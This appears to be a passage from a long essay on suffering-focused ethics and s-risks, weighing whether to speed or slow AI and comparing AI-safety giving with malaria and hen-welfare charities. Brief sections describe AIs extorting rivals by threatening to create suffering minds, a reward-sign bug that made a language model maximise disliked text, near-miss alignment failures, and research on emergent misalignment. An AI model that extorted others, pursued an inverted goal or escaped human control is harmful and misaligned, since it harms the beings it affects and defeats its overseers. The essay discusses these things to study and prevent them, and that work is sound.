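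This could happen with an AI that cared only about humans, or one that cared about nobody. Sotala and Gloor think it could happen even with a classical utilitarian AI. If it took Bostrom's estimate of the lives lost for each second of delay literally, it might send out the first colonising robots that worked, even if they suffered, because designing painless ones would take longer.

How likely this is depends on which programs can suffer. If even simple algorithms can, an AI that didn't care about suffering would probably create a huge amount of it by accident. If suffering requires a particular kind of self-awareness, such an AI might create very little.

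A superintelligence might also cause suffering by simulating minds. To learn about human psychology, it might simulate people in enough detail to make them conscious, experiment on them, and delete them afterwards. It might rerun the evolution of life on Earth, including all the hunger and disease that wild animals went through. Humans could also simulate conscious minds for fun. A player of today's computer games may kill thousands of characters. If a billion people played games in which each fought a thousand conscious enemies, the games would create a trillion minds only for them to be hurt.

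Conflict between AIs could be even worse, because it could make suffering the aim instead of a side effect. An AI could threaten to create minds in agony unless a rival that cares about suffering gives in. This threat would be pointless against an AI whose only goal was to make paperclips, so a compassionate AI is a better target for this kind of extortion. If the compassionate AI refuses, the other may carry out the threat to show that it was serious.

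Finally, developers might almost succeed in giving an AI human values. An AI built only to make paperclips would have no particular reason to create minds, but one with nearly human goals would fill the universe with them, and a small error in those goals might make their lives terrible. The AI could learn the wrong lessons from history, for example from the people in Victorian London who opposed anaesthesia in childbirth because they feared it would give women improper dreams. An AI might also do exactly what its makers asked and give every living person a galaxy to rule without restrictions, and some of those people would certainly be sadists.

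The simplest error of this kind is a reversed sign. If an AI contains an accurate measure of everything humans value, one mistake could make it minimise that measure instead of maximising it. In 2019 OpenAI researchers made this mistake on a small scale while training a language model to write text that people liked. A bug reversed the model's reward overnight, and by morning it was producing only the sexually explicit text that people had rated lowest.

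These are possibilities, and the paper doesn't estimate how probable they are. One good reason for optimism is that almost nobody wants suffering for its own sake. People run factory farms because they produce meat cheaply, and would probably stop if meat grown from cells became cheaper. Carl Shulman, another researcher on the long-term future, has argued that if advanced technology can produce intense pleasure as efficiently as intense pain, even slightly kind civilisations would create more pleasure than pain. That makes a future with more suffering than happiness less likely, but the future could still contain enormous quantities of both. Economic incentives could also increase suffering, because people who were indifferent to it would use suffering workers if they turned out to be more efficient.

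### How superintelligence could prevent suffering

Some of the worst possibilities don't require a superintelligence. Bostrom has imagined an economy of digital workers who compete so hard that they labour without rest until somebody deletes them. Happy workers might be the most productive, but if anxious ones were, firms that cared about their workers' welfare would go bankrupt. Competition could produce this outcome even if nobody wanted it. Sotala and Gloor think a superintelligence powerful enough to control the world could end such competition. It could also forbid cruel games and prevent anyone from later building a cruel or indifferent AI.

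A superintelligence could also relieve existing suffering, including that of wild animals, which people can do little about on their own. If it settled other planets, it could avoid spreading the suffering found in nature there. Digital minds need not suffer either. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom describe the hope of lives full of happiness and free of pain and disease. The philosopher David Pearce has suggested that minds could learn from their mistakes without ever feeling bad, by responding to differences between greater and lesser bliss.

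All of this requires a superintelligence that cares about suffering. Alignment research could make one more likely, but it can also turn complete failures into near misses, which may cause far more suffering. Suppose that without the research, an AI would be unaligned and cause one unit of suffering. With the research, there is a 50% chance of success, which causes a tenth of a unit, a 49% chance of an ordinary failure, and a 1% chance of a near miss that causes 100 units. The expected suffering is then 0.05 + 0.49 + 1, or 1.54 units, so the research makes things worse even though it halves the chance of failure. If a near miss caused only ten units, the total would be 0.64, and the research would be well worth doing. The break-even point is a near miss that causes 46 units.

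Sotala and Gloor therefore recommend work on how AI systems fail, in addition to ordinary alignment research. Developers could give an AI a simple fallback goal in case its main goal proved faulty. Reducing suffering would be a risky fallback goal because it would invite extortion. Developers could also avoid giving early systems a complete account of human values, an idea the paper takes from Yudkowsky. Then a sign error in a system's goal couldn't make it bring about what people most dread.

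### Althaus's test

Magnus Vinding, a co-founder of the Center for Reducing Suffering, contrasts two aims in *Research vs. non-research work to improve the world*. Someone who wants the greatest sum of happiness minus suffering should welcome a future with vast amounts of extreme suffering if it contains enough happiness, while someone who wants as little extreme suffering as possible should not. Weighted views lie in between, and Althaus has proposed a simple test for them. A person compares how much happiness they expect the future to contain for each unit of suffering with how much they would require to make up for that unit. If they expect more than they require, they should want humanity to survive and spread through space.

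Suppose the future will contain 100 units of happiness for each unit of suffering. Someone who requires 10 units of happiness to outweigh one of suffering should want humanity to expand, while someone who requires 1,000 should prefer that it didn't. They may agree on every fact about AI and still disagree about whether preventing extinction does any good. Gloor puts the dividing line for real people very roughly at 100, or perhaps 1,000 to be cautious, when they compare the most extreme happiness and suffering that future technology might make possible.

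In *AMA*, an online question-and-answer session with Tobias Baumann of the Center for Reducing Suffering, one participant thought disagreement about s-risks came mostly from differences in values. Another answer gave both values and factual beliefs a significant role, and credited Althaus with separating the two ratios.

A small chance of disaster can greatly change the expected ratio of happiness to suffering. Suppose there is a 99% chance of a good future with 1,000 units of happiness and one unit of suffering, and a 1% chance of a terrible future with no happiness and 1,000 units of suffering. The expected totals are 990 units of happiness and about 11 of suffering, a ratio of 90, and more than nine tenths of the expected suffering comes from the terrible future. Reducing the chance of the terrible future to 0.1%, and making the good future correspondingly more likely, would raise the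 ratio to about 500. A person who requires 300 units of happiness per unit of suffering would oppose humanity's expansion at the first ratio and support it at the second. She and a classical utilitarian would therefore have good reason to work together on preventing the terrible future, even while they disagreed about extinction.

The test assumes, often wrongly, that if humans didn't expand, the universe would contain no suffering. If humans died out, wild animals would go on suffering, and an AI that killed the humans might settle the galaxies itself. The value of humanity's survival depends on how much happiness and suffering it would add to, or subtract from, what would happen otherwise.

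The test also doesn't help people with absolute or lexical views. They hold that no amount of happiness can make up for the suffering, so they should welcome expansion only if they expect it to prevent more suffering than it causes.

### A one-in-a-million chance

Whether humanity should spread through space is a different question from whether superintelligence should arrive sooner. Imagine that its arrival a year earlier would spare the world one year of present suffering, but that a bad outcome would contain a million times as much suffering as that year. If hurrying raises the probability of the bad outcome by Δp, the expected harm is 1,000,000 × Δp years of present suffering, and the gain is one year. The two cancel when

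Δp = 1/1,000,000.

Any larger increase makes hurrying a mistake. By the same reasoning, reducing the probability by one percentage point would justify 10,000 years of delay.

A million may be far too low. Bostrom's lower estimate is that a settled supercluster would hold 10<sup>23</sup> people. If 1% of them were miserable, there would be about a hundred billion miserable people for every person alive today, and their misery might last for millions of years. The break-even increase in probability would then be far below one in a hundred billion.

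This has the same structure as Bostrom's astronomical waste argument, except that the small change in probability is multiplied by future suffering instead of by lost lives. Some people reject Bostrom's version because they don't think it is a loss if happy people are never born. That objection doesn't apply here, because the future victims would exist and suffer.

Most of the other objections still apply. Nobody can tell whether launching a year earlier raises the risk of a terrible future by one in a million, lowers it by that much or does nothing. The result also depends on how much distant suffering counts. If the terrible future were a thousand years away and its suffering counted for 1% less with each year of distance, the factor of a million would shrink to less than 50, and hurrying would be acceptable unless it raised the risk by more than about 2%. Suffering-focused critics of Bostrom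 often complain that his argument neglects people in pain today, but such people hardly affect the decision under their argument either.

The calculation can also favour speed. If an early, compassionate superintelligence would prevent a cruel government from building one later, arriving a year sooner might reduce the risk by more than one in a million. The calculation mainly shows that the year of present suffering is a minor consideration for anyone who takes s-risks seriously, so they should want whichever date makes a terrible future least likely. Someone who cares only about those now alive and in pain has much more reason to hurry, although a launch that goes wrong could kill them or make their suffering worse.

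### Tomasik's case for going slower

Brian Tomasik, who has long written about reducing suffering, argues in *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2013) that faster technology is probably bad on balance, because it produces powerful tools before people have worked out how to use them well. Developers in an arms race build whatever helps them win, so they are less likely to spend time on safeguards against suffering subroutines or conscious simulations.

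He compares slow technological progress to the slow growth of a crystal, which leaves fewer defects. A society that advances slowly may likewise have time to fix its problems at one level of technology before it reaches the next. He also imagines people in the Middle Ages advancing so fast that they were soon about to build general AI. Their ideas and institutions would have improved quickly too, but they would have missed centuries of moral and political progress, so their AI would presumably have had worse values than ours.

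This argument is about how wise people are when AI arrives, not how quickly they are becoming wiser. Suppose AI arrives when the world economy is four times its present size, which would take 70 years at 2% annual growth and 35 years at 4%. The faster growth leaves people wiser at that point only if it more than doubles the rate at which they become wiser. So claims that prosperity makes people more tolerant may well be true without being a reason to hurry.

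The analogies are weaker than this reasoning. Societies, unlike crystals, can fight wars and forget what they have learned. Much of the moral progress since the Middle Ages also depended on technology, including the printing press, so slower medieval economic growth might have delayed moral progress as well as technology.

Tomasik himself raises several objections. Conditions may be unusually good now, and waiting might mean building AI during a new cold war between the United States and China. Growth also encourages trade and gives people less reason to fight over a fixed amount of wealth. Slower growth could even speed AI up, if it led to wars in which governments spent heavily on military research. If only the most careful developers slowed down, the careless ones would win the race. He concludes that the effects of economic growth are unclear and that speeding it up is unlikely to be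 the best use of anyone's money in any case.

Tomasik is more confident about particular technologies. He would rather not speed up computer hardware, since cheaper computing lets more groups join the race and gives them less time to think. He also thinks hastening artificial consciousness would be harmful. Some researchers defend work on it as a way to make people consider the ethical questions early, but he replies that philosophers already have plenty of material. He credits Shulman with the objection that AI may advance at a pace that has little to do with the rest of the economy. Slower economic growth would then be a very poor way to gain time for thinking about AI. This objection has become more important since the essay appeared, because AI now helps to develop its successors and its pace depends little on the rest of the economy.

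In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, Tomasik says he would like governments to spend less on AI research. He considers slow development crucial because it lets people correct an AI's values repeatedly while it is still weak. But he doesn't expect development to stop, and he thinks digital intelligence will almost inevitably overtake humans if technology keeps advancing. An absolute negative utilitarian might like never building a superintelligence, but one group's refusal would leave others to build one, and they might care less about suffering. Never building one is an option only if nearly everyone agrees to it and can enforce the agreement.

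### What the two research centres are doing

The Center on Long-Term Risk and the Center for Reducing Suffering are the main organisations that work on s-risks. Neither's plans for 2026 include a campaign to speed AI up or slow it down. Both are also very small. At the end of 2025, the first asked donors for $400,000 and the second asked for $200,000. The $200,000 would pay for the equivalent of three full-time staff.

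The Center on Long-Term Risk concentrates on how AI systems will behave, particularly towards each other. Its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* describes work on "emergent misalignment", in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour becomes malicious in general. Staff at the centre helped to discover this and led research on a partial remedy called inoculation prompting. Researchers add an instruction asking for the bad behaviour to the training examples, so the model learns to misbehave when told to rather than by default. The centre has also studied whether training on zero-sum games makes models spiteful, but it has not yet published the results. A spiteful AI might create suffering for its own sake, while an indifferent one would do so only when that was useful.

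The centre's other main project concerns "safe Pareto improvements", changes to how AIs bargain that leave every party at least as well off as it would otherwise have been. For example, two AIs about to go to war might instead agree to calculate who would win and divide the territory accordingly, so that each gets what the war would have given it without the destruction. The centre is drafting proposals for AI companies that would make their systems more likely to bargain this way. It is also studying when the proposals could backfire, a concern the *2025 Plans* had already raised.

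This caution is sensible. Anyone who teaches AIs to resist threats, for instance, has to consider whether other AIs would respond with worse threats. But it also means the people who know most about s-risks are still working out which interventions reliably reduce them, so donors shouldn't expect quick results.

The Center for Reducing Suffering does more philosophy and education. Its plans for 2026, listed in *CRS Fundraiser 2025* (2025), include an introductory fellowship, new research and a book by Vinding. In *The Case for Suffering-Focused AI Governance*, the centre says that AI could greatly reduce suffering or increase it astronomically, for example through misuse, conflict or the concentration of power.

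In *Thoughts on AI pause*, Vinding (2024) doesn't oppose campaigning for a pause in AI development, but he considers the benefits of any realistic pause highly uncertain and thinks other work is probably more useful. He thinks the debate too often treats every future without an AI takeover as a success, although humans in control of advanced AI could cause severe suffering themselves. He finds it unclear whether such a future would contain less suffering than one that AI controlled. A pause might also give more groups time to catch up, which would make conflict between several powerful AIs more likely. This objection applies mainly if only the leading companies pause. If governments made all developers pause, and the developers used the time to find out which systems can suffer and how to prevent extortion, people who put suffering first would have much more to gain.

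### Does this view welcome extinction?

In 1958 the philosopher R. N. Smart pointed out that under negative utilitarianism, a ruler with a weapon that could kill everyone instantly and painlessly seems to have a duty to use it, since nobody would ever suffer again. Most people find this conclusion monstrous and take it as proof that the view is wrong. The objection also applies to weighted views when the future fails Althaus's test.

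One reply is that extinction wouldn't end suffering. *Questioning the Value of Extinction Risk Reduction* argues that how humanity dies out matters, because wild animals might survive. Tomasik distinguishes engineered diseases, which could kill everyone without sending anything into space, from a general AI, which would probably colonise the galaxy. He therefore considers AI safety much more important than preventing extinction by other means. Most attempts to wipe out humanity would also leave survivors in practice. Gloor guesses that a catastrophic pandemic or nuclear war would have an 80 to 90% chance of only delaying space settlement. The survivors' descendants would probably settle space eventually, perhaps with crueller values. These are good reasons for a negative utilitarian not to try to cause extinction, but they don't answer Smart's thought experiment, in which the weapon works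 perfectly.

Defenders can also reply that classical utilitarians have the same problem. If classical utilitarians became convinced that the future would contain more suffering than happiness, they too should use the weapon. They should even kill everyone painlessly if they could create slightly happier people as replacements. The problem may therefore be judging acts only by their results. Someone can give priority to suffering and still believe that people have a right not to be killed. This is probably the best reply, though it means giving up a purely utilitarian view.

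Many suffering-focused writers rely instead on cooperation. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Essays on Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2023) include "Why altruists should be cooperative". Sotala and Gloor recommend looking for measures that reduce extinction risks or s-risks without making the other worse, and Gloor says that nobody should sabotage other people's efforts. People who put suffering first are a small minority, and they need the help of AI developers who mostly want humanity to flourish. They would lose that help if they became known for welcoming extinction. The argument is convincing as a guide to what these people should do, even if they are sure of their values, though a critic may object that mass murder is wrong for better reasons than its effect on one's reputation.

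Cooperation doesn't remove every conflict. Tomasik probably opposes shelters that would help civilisation recover from a disaster, because they make space settlement more likely without making the settlers any kinder. In his example, shelters have ten supporters and one opponent. If education makes both groups a hundred times larger, the supporters' majority grows from 9 to 900, and people like him are worse off even though the proportions haven't changed. He hopes there are few such cases.

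Moral uncertainty is another reason for restraint. Someone who thinks suffering probably matters most, but accepts that she might be wrong, should hesitate before doing anything irreversible that would be the worst possible act on other moral views. People who want to prevent extinction sometimes go further and argue that she should put survival first, because wiser descendants can decide later whether to settle space. Gloor thinks this argument is much weaker than it sounds, because descendants who are wise, compassionate and in control are the least likely to cause enormous suffering. The danger comes from futures where such people never get to decide, and human survival alone does not prevent those. His point is a reason to think survival isn't enough, but not a reason to want extinction, which would leave no one to help the remaining animals.

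## Should someone who wants less suffering help now or work on AI?

A $5,000 donation can buy enough mosquito nets to save about one child's life. The same donation to AI safety might do far more good or none, and the donor would never find out which. People choosing a career face a similar decision between work with visible results and work on a danger that may never arrive. The answer depends on what each option achieves and on whether today's suffering can wait for a superintelligence to deal with it.

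### What the money buys

The best-tested figures come from global health. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities*, which the charity evaluator last updated in September 2025, puts the average cost of saving a life at $3,500 for vitamin A supplements, $4,000 for malaria medicine, $4,500 for cash payments to Nigerian parents who have their babies vaccinated, and $5,500 for mosquito nets. Such estimates apply the fall in deaths measured in trials to the places where a charity works. A net costs about $6, so saving one life takes about 900 nets, most of which go to people who would have survived anyway.

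These figures are averages for grants made from 2022 to 2024, so the main uncertainty is what the next dollar will buy. *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) reports that GiveWell made $418 million in grants in 2025 and expects to make about $1 billion this year. To spend the extra money, GiveWell lowered its bar for a grant from 8 times its benchmark to 6 times. A programme that barely clears the new bar does three quarters as much good per dollar as one that barely cleared the old one. But most grants are still well above the bar, and cuts in foreign aid have left good programmes short of money, so the average cost of saving a life may not have risen much.

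Campaigns to get hens out of cages help far more individuals per dollar. Rethink Priorities, a research group that compares charitable causes, estimates that cage-free work by the charity The Humane League helps about 10 hens per dollar (range 3.6 to 29). It gave equal weight to two estimates. One, from Animal Charity Evaluators, was 11 hens per dollar (range 2 to 44). The other started with the charity's own count of 2 hens per dollar from 2015 to 2024. Rethink Priorities multiplied that by 6 to 15, because the campaigns also bring the change sooner for hens the charity had not counted. It then cut the result by 70%, which it calls "a rough guess", because new donations probably achieve less than past ones did.

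An even bigger uncertainty is how much a hen's suffering matters compared with a person's. Suppose $4,500 either saves a child who will live another 60 years or gives 45,000 hens one year each outside a cage. The two are equally good if a year outside a cage benefits a hen as much as about twelve more hours of life benefit a person. If the hen benefits more than that, giving to the hens does more good. A donor who cares only about suffering has further reason to choose the hens, because most of what the child gains is ordinary life rather than relief from pain.

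AI safety has no comparable evidence. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* rates randomised trials of such work as impossible and recommends estimating intermediate results instead. Economists can still estimate how much spending would be worthwhile, and Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, does so from what people will pay to avoid other dangers. On that basis, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head. In most of the scenarios he considers, this justifies spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI risk, even if future generations are given no weight.

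That does not make AI safety the best use of a donation, because a society that values a life at $10 million should be even more willing to save one for $4,500. In Jones's baseline, spending a year's GDP lowers the risk of extinction from 1% to 0.75%. If the United States spent its GDP of roughly $30 trillion and all eight billion people benefited, that would save 20 million lives on average, at $1.5 million each. But if $5 billion lowered the risk from 10% to 9%, each life would cost about $60. The largest uncertainty by far is how much risk a dollar removes. Nobody has measured this, so Jones tries values ranging from almost no effect to almost complete success.

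To match GiveWell's charities at $4,500 a life, a billion dollars spent on AI safety would have to reduce the risk of extinction by about 0.003 percentage points, or one in 36,000. That seems a modest reduction if the risk is several per cent and good research can lower it, but research that developers ignored would not achieve it. These figures count only lives, so a donor who worries mainly about s-risks would also need to know how likely a terrible future is and how much a grant changes that likelihood.

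### Can other problems wait for superintelligence?

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) consider an argument for leaving almost every problem except AI alignment until later. They expect AI that can replace human researchers to produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade. The argument is that if the resulting superintelligence is badly misaligned, it will take over and our other problems will no longer matter, and if it is aligned, it can solve them for us.

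MacAskill and Moorhouse think this is right in some cases. If AI will soon make drug discovery much faster, paying people to search for drug candidates by hand today has limited value, because their work would matter only until the AI arrived and produced far more. Nanotechnology and technology for shaping human preferences can mostly wait too, because they will probably come late.

But they don't think the argument always holds. Some problems arrive before the AI that could solve them. For example, a group might use a fairly advanced AI to seize control of a country. A later superintelligence could not restore the balance of power if the same group controlled it. Other problems come later but need work early. Countries are already setting norms for autonomous weapons. New treaties take years to negotiate, and whoever is in office when superintelligence arrives will probably still be there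 for the most important decisions.

Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of controlling everything, so both could agree in advance to share. A country that had already built a superintelligence would no longer have a reason to agree. The two authors also suggest a temporary ban on sending probes to settle space beyond the Solar System, to allow time for superintelligent advice on how to govern space. People who fear that settlement would spread suffering have a particular reason to like that idea.

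These exceptions are mostly about who will control the future and how. Someone in pain today has the simpler objection that work done now still helps people in the years before the AI arrives, as the drug example suggests. A child with malaria needs help during those years.

### Suffering before the transition

A superintelligence could prevent future cases of malaria, but it couldn't undo the fever of a child who had already died of it. Nobody suffers if a question in physics stays unsolved until 2035, but problems like malaria and the caging of hens do harm in the meantime. Better farms later won't help a hen that has already spent her life in a cage.

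This is a good answer to people who say that present problems can wait, but it is less effective against those who say that the same money would prevent more suffering if spent on AI. *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* (2016), an essay from the Center on Long-Term Risk, argues that most improvements fade as societies change, whereas a superintelligence might keep its goals for millions of years. Shaping those goals could therefore affect far more suffering than any charity could relieve this decade. Future suffering can't be undone either, so the permanence of the child's pain doesn't give her priority over a later victim, unless her case is more certain or people owe more to those already alive.

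How soon a project starts helping people matters. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that AI makes a relief project unnecessary. A mosquito net protects people as soon as they hang it up, so it keeps nearly all its expected value. A project that starts helping people only after 15 years keeps about a fifth, or almost three quarters if the yearly chance is 2%. Someone who expects slow progress can reasonably fund a school or a twenty-year research programme, while someone who expects superintelligence by 2035 should prefer mosquito nets, vaccines and treatments for pain.

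Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which advises large donors and makes grants on their behalf, discusses some of AI's consequences for global health in its *Request for Proposals*. It expects AI to speed up the review of scientific literature, the choice of drug targets and the design of molecules, so paying people to do this work by the old methods becomes less valuable. Training young people for call centres or outsourced software work also looks doubtful if AI takes those jobs.

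AI makes other projects more useful. If it produces many new treatments, poor countries will need places to test them, regulators who can approve them and ways to deliver them. Developing these also takes years, but AI does not replace them, so a long wait is not always a reason to avoid a project. Governments that rely on taxes from wages may need other sources of revenue, and aid agencies may need plans for spending much larger sums. Coefficient Giving expects to spend $10 million to $30 million on such work, a small amount compared with its grants for nets and medicines.

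AI could make campaigns for farm animals more or less valuable. Coefficient Giving estimates that reforms its grantees have already helped to win will, if they stay in place, improve the lives of another 10 billion animals over ten years. Cheap meat grown without animals would make some of these reforms unnecessary. But if rising incomes increase the number of farmed animals first, rules on their treatment will matter more.

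### Living to see it

A person saved now may still be alive when a superintelligence arrives, which could make saving her much more valuable than it looks. How much more depends on one's forecast. Suppose a malaria charity saves a child who would ordinarily live another 60 years. If the transition to superintelligence goes well and the resulting medicine reaches her, she lives for 1,400 years, the figure in Bostrom's model. If the transition goes badly, she dies in ten years. The table shows her life expectancy under three invented forecasts.

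| Forecast | Goes well and reaches her | Catastrophe | No great change | Expected years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 50% | 20% | 30% | 720 |
| Sceptic about AI | 2% | 1% | 97% | 86 |
| Pessimist | 1% | 90% | 9% | 28 |

For the optimist, saving the child is worth 12 times as much as in a world without AI. For the sceptic, it is worth about 1.4 times as much, and that depends mostly on a 2% chance. For the pessimist, it is worth less than half as much, because the child will probably die young anyway. The chance that the benefits reach her matters as much as the chance that the AI is safe. If rich countries kept the new medicine to themselves for sixty years, the optimist's 50% chance would fall almost to zero.

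The date matters even more for the old and sick. Charities usually rank a treatment that gives a patient five more years below saving a child, since it adds fewer years. But if there is a 10% chance that superintelligence will arrive and cure the patient within those five years, the treatment adds about 140 years on average. If superintelligence is at least twenty years away, the treatment adds only five.

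These long lives also strengthen the case for AI safety. An average person killed in ten years' time would lose about 30 years of ordinary life, or about 1,400 years if the alternative were a transition that went well. On the optimist's figures, then, the prospect of a very long life multiplies the value of saving a child by 12 and the value of preventing a catastrophe by over 40. That prospect is a poor reason to prefer mosquito nets to AI safety, though it does show why nets shouldn't be dismissed as pointless.

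It will also carry little weight with someone who cares only about suffering. On that view, a thousand happy years add nothing, and the reason to treat a sick child is that she is in pain now. It doesn't help hens either, since farmers will have killed nearly every hen now alive long before the transition.

### What an AI learns to care about

Some work done now might influence how a superintelligence treats beings that can suffer. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that developers have to decide which values an AI should have, as well as how to give it any values at all. AI companies write documents called model specs that describe how their systems should behave. Early specs could set standards that carry over to superintelligent advisers. If those specs leave out animals, later systems may ignore animals.

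*Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* suggests promoting particular values among the groups most likely to control an AI's goals. It warns that this will achieve nothing if researchers never learn how to give an AI the values they choose. Work on values and work on technical safety therefore depend on each other. For an AI to protect animals, for example, whoever controls it must care about them and be able to make it follow instructions.

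It is less clear that ordinary farm campaigns have this effect. A supermarket that stops selling eggs from caged hens may only want the protesters to go away. But once cages are illegal or rare, people may come to regard them as cruel, and developers who want their AI to share ordinary people's values might then include some concern for hens. This could take decades, while developers might settle on lasting rules for their AI within a few years. Anyone whose main aim is to influence those rules should probably talk to the people who write them. The campaign is still worthwhile for the hens it helps today, even if it doesn't change people's values.

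### Should suffering-reducers focus on AI?

The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Should Suffering-Reducers Focus on AI?* gives arguments for and against. The argument for focusing on AI is that advanced AI could let harmful values dominate the future permanently. A government or company might use it to entrench its own power, or humans might lose control to one AI or to several. Even without permanent domination, AI could lead to wars, more factory farming or artificial minds that suffer. Nobody knows how probable these outcomes are, but the paper argues that they would be terrible enough to justify trying to prevent them while people still can.

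However, the centre also reports doubts about the technology. Current models have serious weaknesses, and many experts question whether today's methods can lead to superintelligence. AI has been through periods of hype before. It may also be a "normal technology" that spreads gradually, as electricity did.

Some of the doubts about what AI can do are now out of date. The centre itself mentions METR's finding that the length of the tasks AI systems can complete has grown exponentially. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that by March 2026 METR was running out of tasks hard enough to measure the best models, and Anthropic's coding system had written a C compiler and helped to build another of the company's products. The chief executive, Alexander Berger, had spent most of his time at Coefficient Giving on global health, and was at first sceptical that work on AI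 was as important as his colleagues believed. He writes that he half expected progress to slow down each year, but it didn't. METR's later estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic is further evidence against those doubts. It is no longer reasonable to put off thinking about AI on the grounds that current systems seem weak, although a superintelligence could still be further away than the optimists expect.

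The doubt about how fast AI will spread has held up better. A very capable system can still take years to change hospitals and farms, as the slow progress of AI-designed drugs shows. The centre's other objections don't depend on how capable AI is. Powerful companies and governments are driving the technology, and a small group of altruists may not be able to steer them. Even successful alignment research could make AI easier to misuse. AI also already gets a lot of attention, so one more donor or researcher may make less difference there than on a neglected problem.

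That last point is stronger now than when *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* argued that people neglect the far future, but it applies less to work on s-risks than to AI safety in general. Funding for AI safety has grown enormously, while the two main organisations working on s-risks asked for only $600,000 between them at the end of 2025. A donor who shares their concerns could still make a noticeable difference to their budgets.

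The centre recommends taking AI seriously without neglecting everything else. It favours building a community around suffering-focused AI governance and researching neglected subjects such as artificial suffering, cooperation between AIs and worst-case safety. These are sensible choices for people who don't know which future to expect. Because AI is moving fast, the centre also thinks people should be ready to act more directly if necessary. Anyone who hopes to influence the rules that AI companies write for their systems may soon need to.

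### What the largest funders do

Coefficient Giving is spending much more on both. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, its grants for AI safety and security rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025 and should exceed $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August alone. One grant of $160 million went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation. In March, Berger had warned that AI giving might not increase dramatically this year.

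In July, Coefficient Giving raised its 2026 contribution to GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion. Its two biggest commitments this year, one to AI and one to present needs, are therefore about the same size. It is also giving more for farm animals. The balance was similar in 2025, since Coefficient Giving's *Cool Things Our Global Health & Wellbeing Grantees Accomplished in 2025* (2026) counts more than $400 million in grants to help people and farm animals.

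Coefficient Giving's reasons for the two increases overlap. It is spending more on AI because transformative AI may come within a few years, and because it wants organisations to be ready for a wave of new donations. New donations are also its main reason for giving more to health. It explains in *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) that if other donors are going to fund similar programmes later, it can save more lives by giving now, while the best opportunities still lack money. It will therefore now pay up to about $100 for a year of healthy life, twice as much as before.

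AI is a secondary reason for spending the health money faster. If the transition goes well, it could make the world so rich that poor people need much less charity afterwards. MacAskill and Moorhouse's drug example suggests that people should leave some work for AI. Coefficient Giving uses the same forecast to conclude that a fixed budget for relief should be spent early, while it is most needed. Both can be right, because the drug example is about research whose results AI will soon surpass, while relief is for people who need help before then.

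The plan is risky because the expected donations depend on the price of some very volatile assets and on how much their owners give away. Coefficient Giving's *We're Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) says the future money is as likely to be much larger than expected as it is to be low or zero. If it never arrives, programmes that grew quickly this year may have to shrink, but the money spent early would not be wasted, because the children those programmes saved would still be alive.

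In March 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the charity linked to the AI company, announced that it would spend at least $1 billion over the following year on life sciences and curing diseases, jobs, community programmes and AI resilience, which means preparing society for dangers that AI might bring. It has also promised $25 billion over a longer period for curing diseases and AI resilience. The foundation argues that better AI won't benefit everyone unless somebody turns new capabilities into treatments and services. One of its projects uses AI to look for ways to prevent and treat Alzheimer's disease. The foundation hopes AI can relieve suffering soon this way, but it would take longer than handing out bed nets, because any new drug would still have to go through trials.

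Present needs still get the larger share of the money that passes through organisations promoting evidence-based giving. *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026* roughly estimates that about half goes to global health, about 30% to reducing catastrophic risks (up from 20% in 2024), and 10% to animals. Coefficient Giving and GiveWell dominate the total, so these shares mostly reflect their decisions rather than the preferences of smaller donors. The shares also don't show where a dollar does the most good, and Rethink Priorities' *Frequently asked questions* notes that very little rigorous research compares different causes.

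Coefficient Giving says staff time is the main constraint on its AI work, and that the field has more promising projects than people to run them. GiveWell says needs far exceed the money it can raise. Someone choosing a career could therefore work on AI safety, if she has the right skills, and give part of her salary to a malaria charity or a campaign for hens. If she earned $100,000 a year and gave a tenth of it to GiveWell's charities, she would save about 90 lives over forty years. Her AI work would save as many if it lowered the risk of extinction by one part in 90 million, though no one could tell whether it had.

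## How can one choose when unsure about values and consequences?

A donor may find the person-affecting, total and suffering-focused views all partly convincing, and have no idea how delaying AI by a year would affect the world in 2200, but she still has to decide how to spend her money. Her first problem is moral uncertainty, which means being unsure which moral view is right, rather than about the facts. Philosophers paid it little attention until the end of the 20th century, apart from some Catholic theologians in the 16th and 17th centuries, according to *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021). Her second problem is how to act when nobody can foresee the long-run effects of any option. Some of the most radical arguments about this second problem appeared in 2025 and 2026.

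### Three views and a million dollars

Suppose the donor has $1 million. Her credence (degree of belief) is 50% in a person-affecting view, 30% in the total view and 20% in a suffering-focused view. She can use the money to hasten AI, delay it for safety, relieve suffering now, or work against s-risks. The table shows how good spending the whole sum on each option would be on each view. A negative number means the spending does harm. The numbers are invented for illustration and rest on the assumption that AI is safe enough for speed to benefit people alive today, which may be false.

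| View | Credence | Hasten AI | Delay it for safety | Relieve suffering now | Work against s-risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person-affecting | 50% | 10 | −10 | 8 | 0 |
| Total | 30% | −10,000 | 10,000 | 8 | 1,000 |
| Suffering-focused | 20% | −1,000 | 500 | 5 | 5,000 |

The simplest rule is to follow the view she finds most likely, which means hastening AI. But the result depends on how she sorts her beliefs. If she splits the person-affecting view into a version that counts only people alive now and one that also counts people who will exist anyway, and gives each 25%, the total view becomes the most likely at 30%, and she should delay AI instead. The rule also ignores the stakes, since hastening AI is only 2 points better than relief on the view she favours but does 10,000 points of harm on another.

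### Expected choiceworthiness

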